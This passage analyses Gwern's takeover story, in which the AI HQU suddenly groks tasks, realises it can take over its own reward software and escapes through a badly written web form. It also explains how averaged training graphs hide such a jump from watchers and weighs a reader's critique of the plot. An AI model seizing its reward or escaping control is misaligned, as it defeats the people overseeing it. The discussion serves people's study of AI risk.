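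In Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), the jump happens during training. A researcher at a fictional company, MoogleBook, starts a routine overnight run of a system called HQU, which uses evolutionary search to improve agents on a huge range of games, websites and programming tasks. During the run, HQU "groks" a set of tasks. Grokking is a real effect in which a network that already fits its training examples perfectly suddenly starts to do well on new ones. HQU now has a concept of itself as an agent in a world. It works out that its reward is software it could take over, and it escapes through a badly written web form. Researchers in the story had thought this would take models at least a hundred times larger.

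Nobody in Gwern's story is watching the logs, and Gwern adds that watching wouldn't have helped, because the graphs average over everything HQU is learning and the change is "merely a little bump". If a graph averages a thousand tasks, for example, and the system goes from failing ten of them to solving all ten, the line rises by only one percentage point. Schaeffer and colleagues warned that harsh scoring can make a jump appear where there is none, but here the averaging hides a real jump.

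Gwern presents the story as grounded in current research and fills it with references to papers. One reader who knew many of those papers objected that they don't combine into a working machine. The reader couldn't tell whether the system's understanding of the world exists only within a single run, in which case the system would discard it at the end and start again. Evolutionary search also needs an enormous number of such runs, and if computers in the story can perform that many, simpler systems should have become dangerous long before. The reader also thought the plot didn't need grokking, since any other sudden gain would have had the same effect.

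Gwern's text answers the question about lost understanding, because HQU copies what it has learned from each episode into the next. It explains less well why nothing simpler got there first. Its explanation is an unusual training setting and "a bit of luck", which a forecaster can't rely on as a novelist can. The complaint about grokking is fair but matters little, since the same average would have hidden any sudden gain on a small enough share of the tasks.
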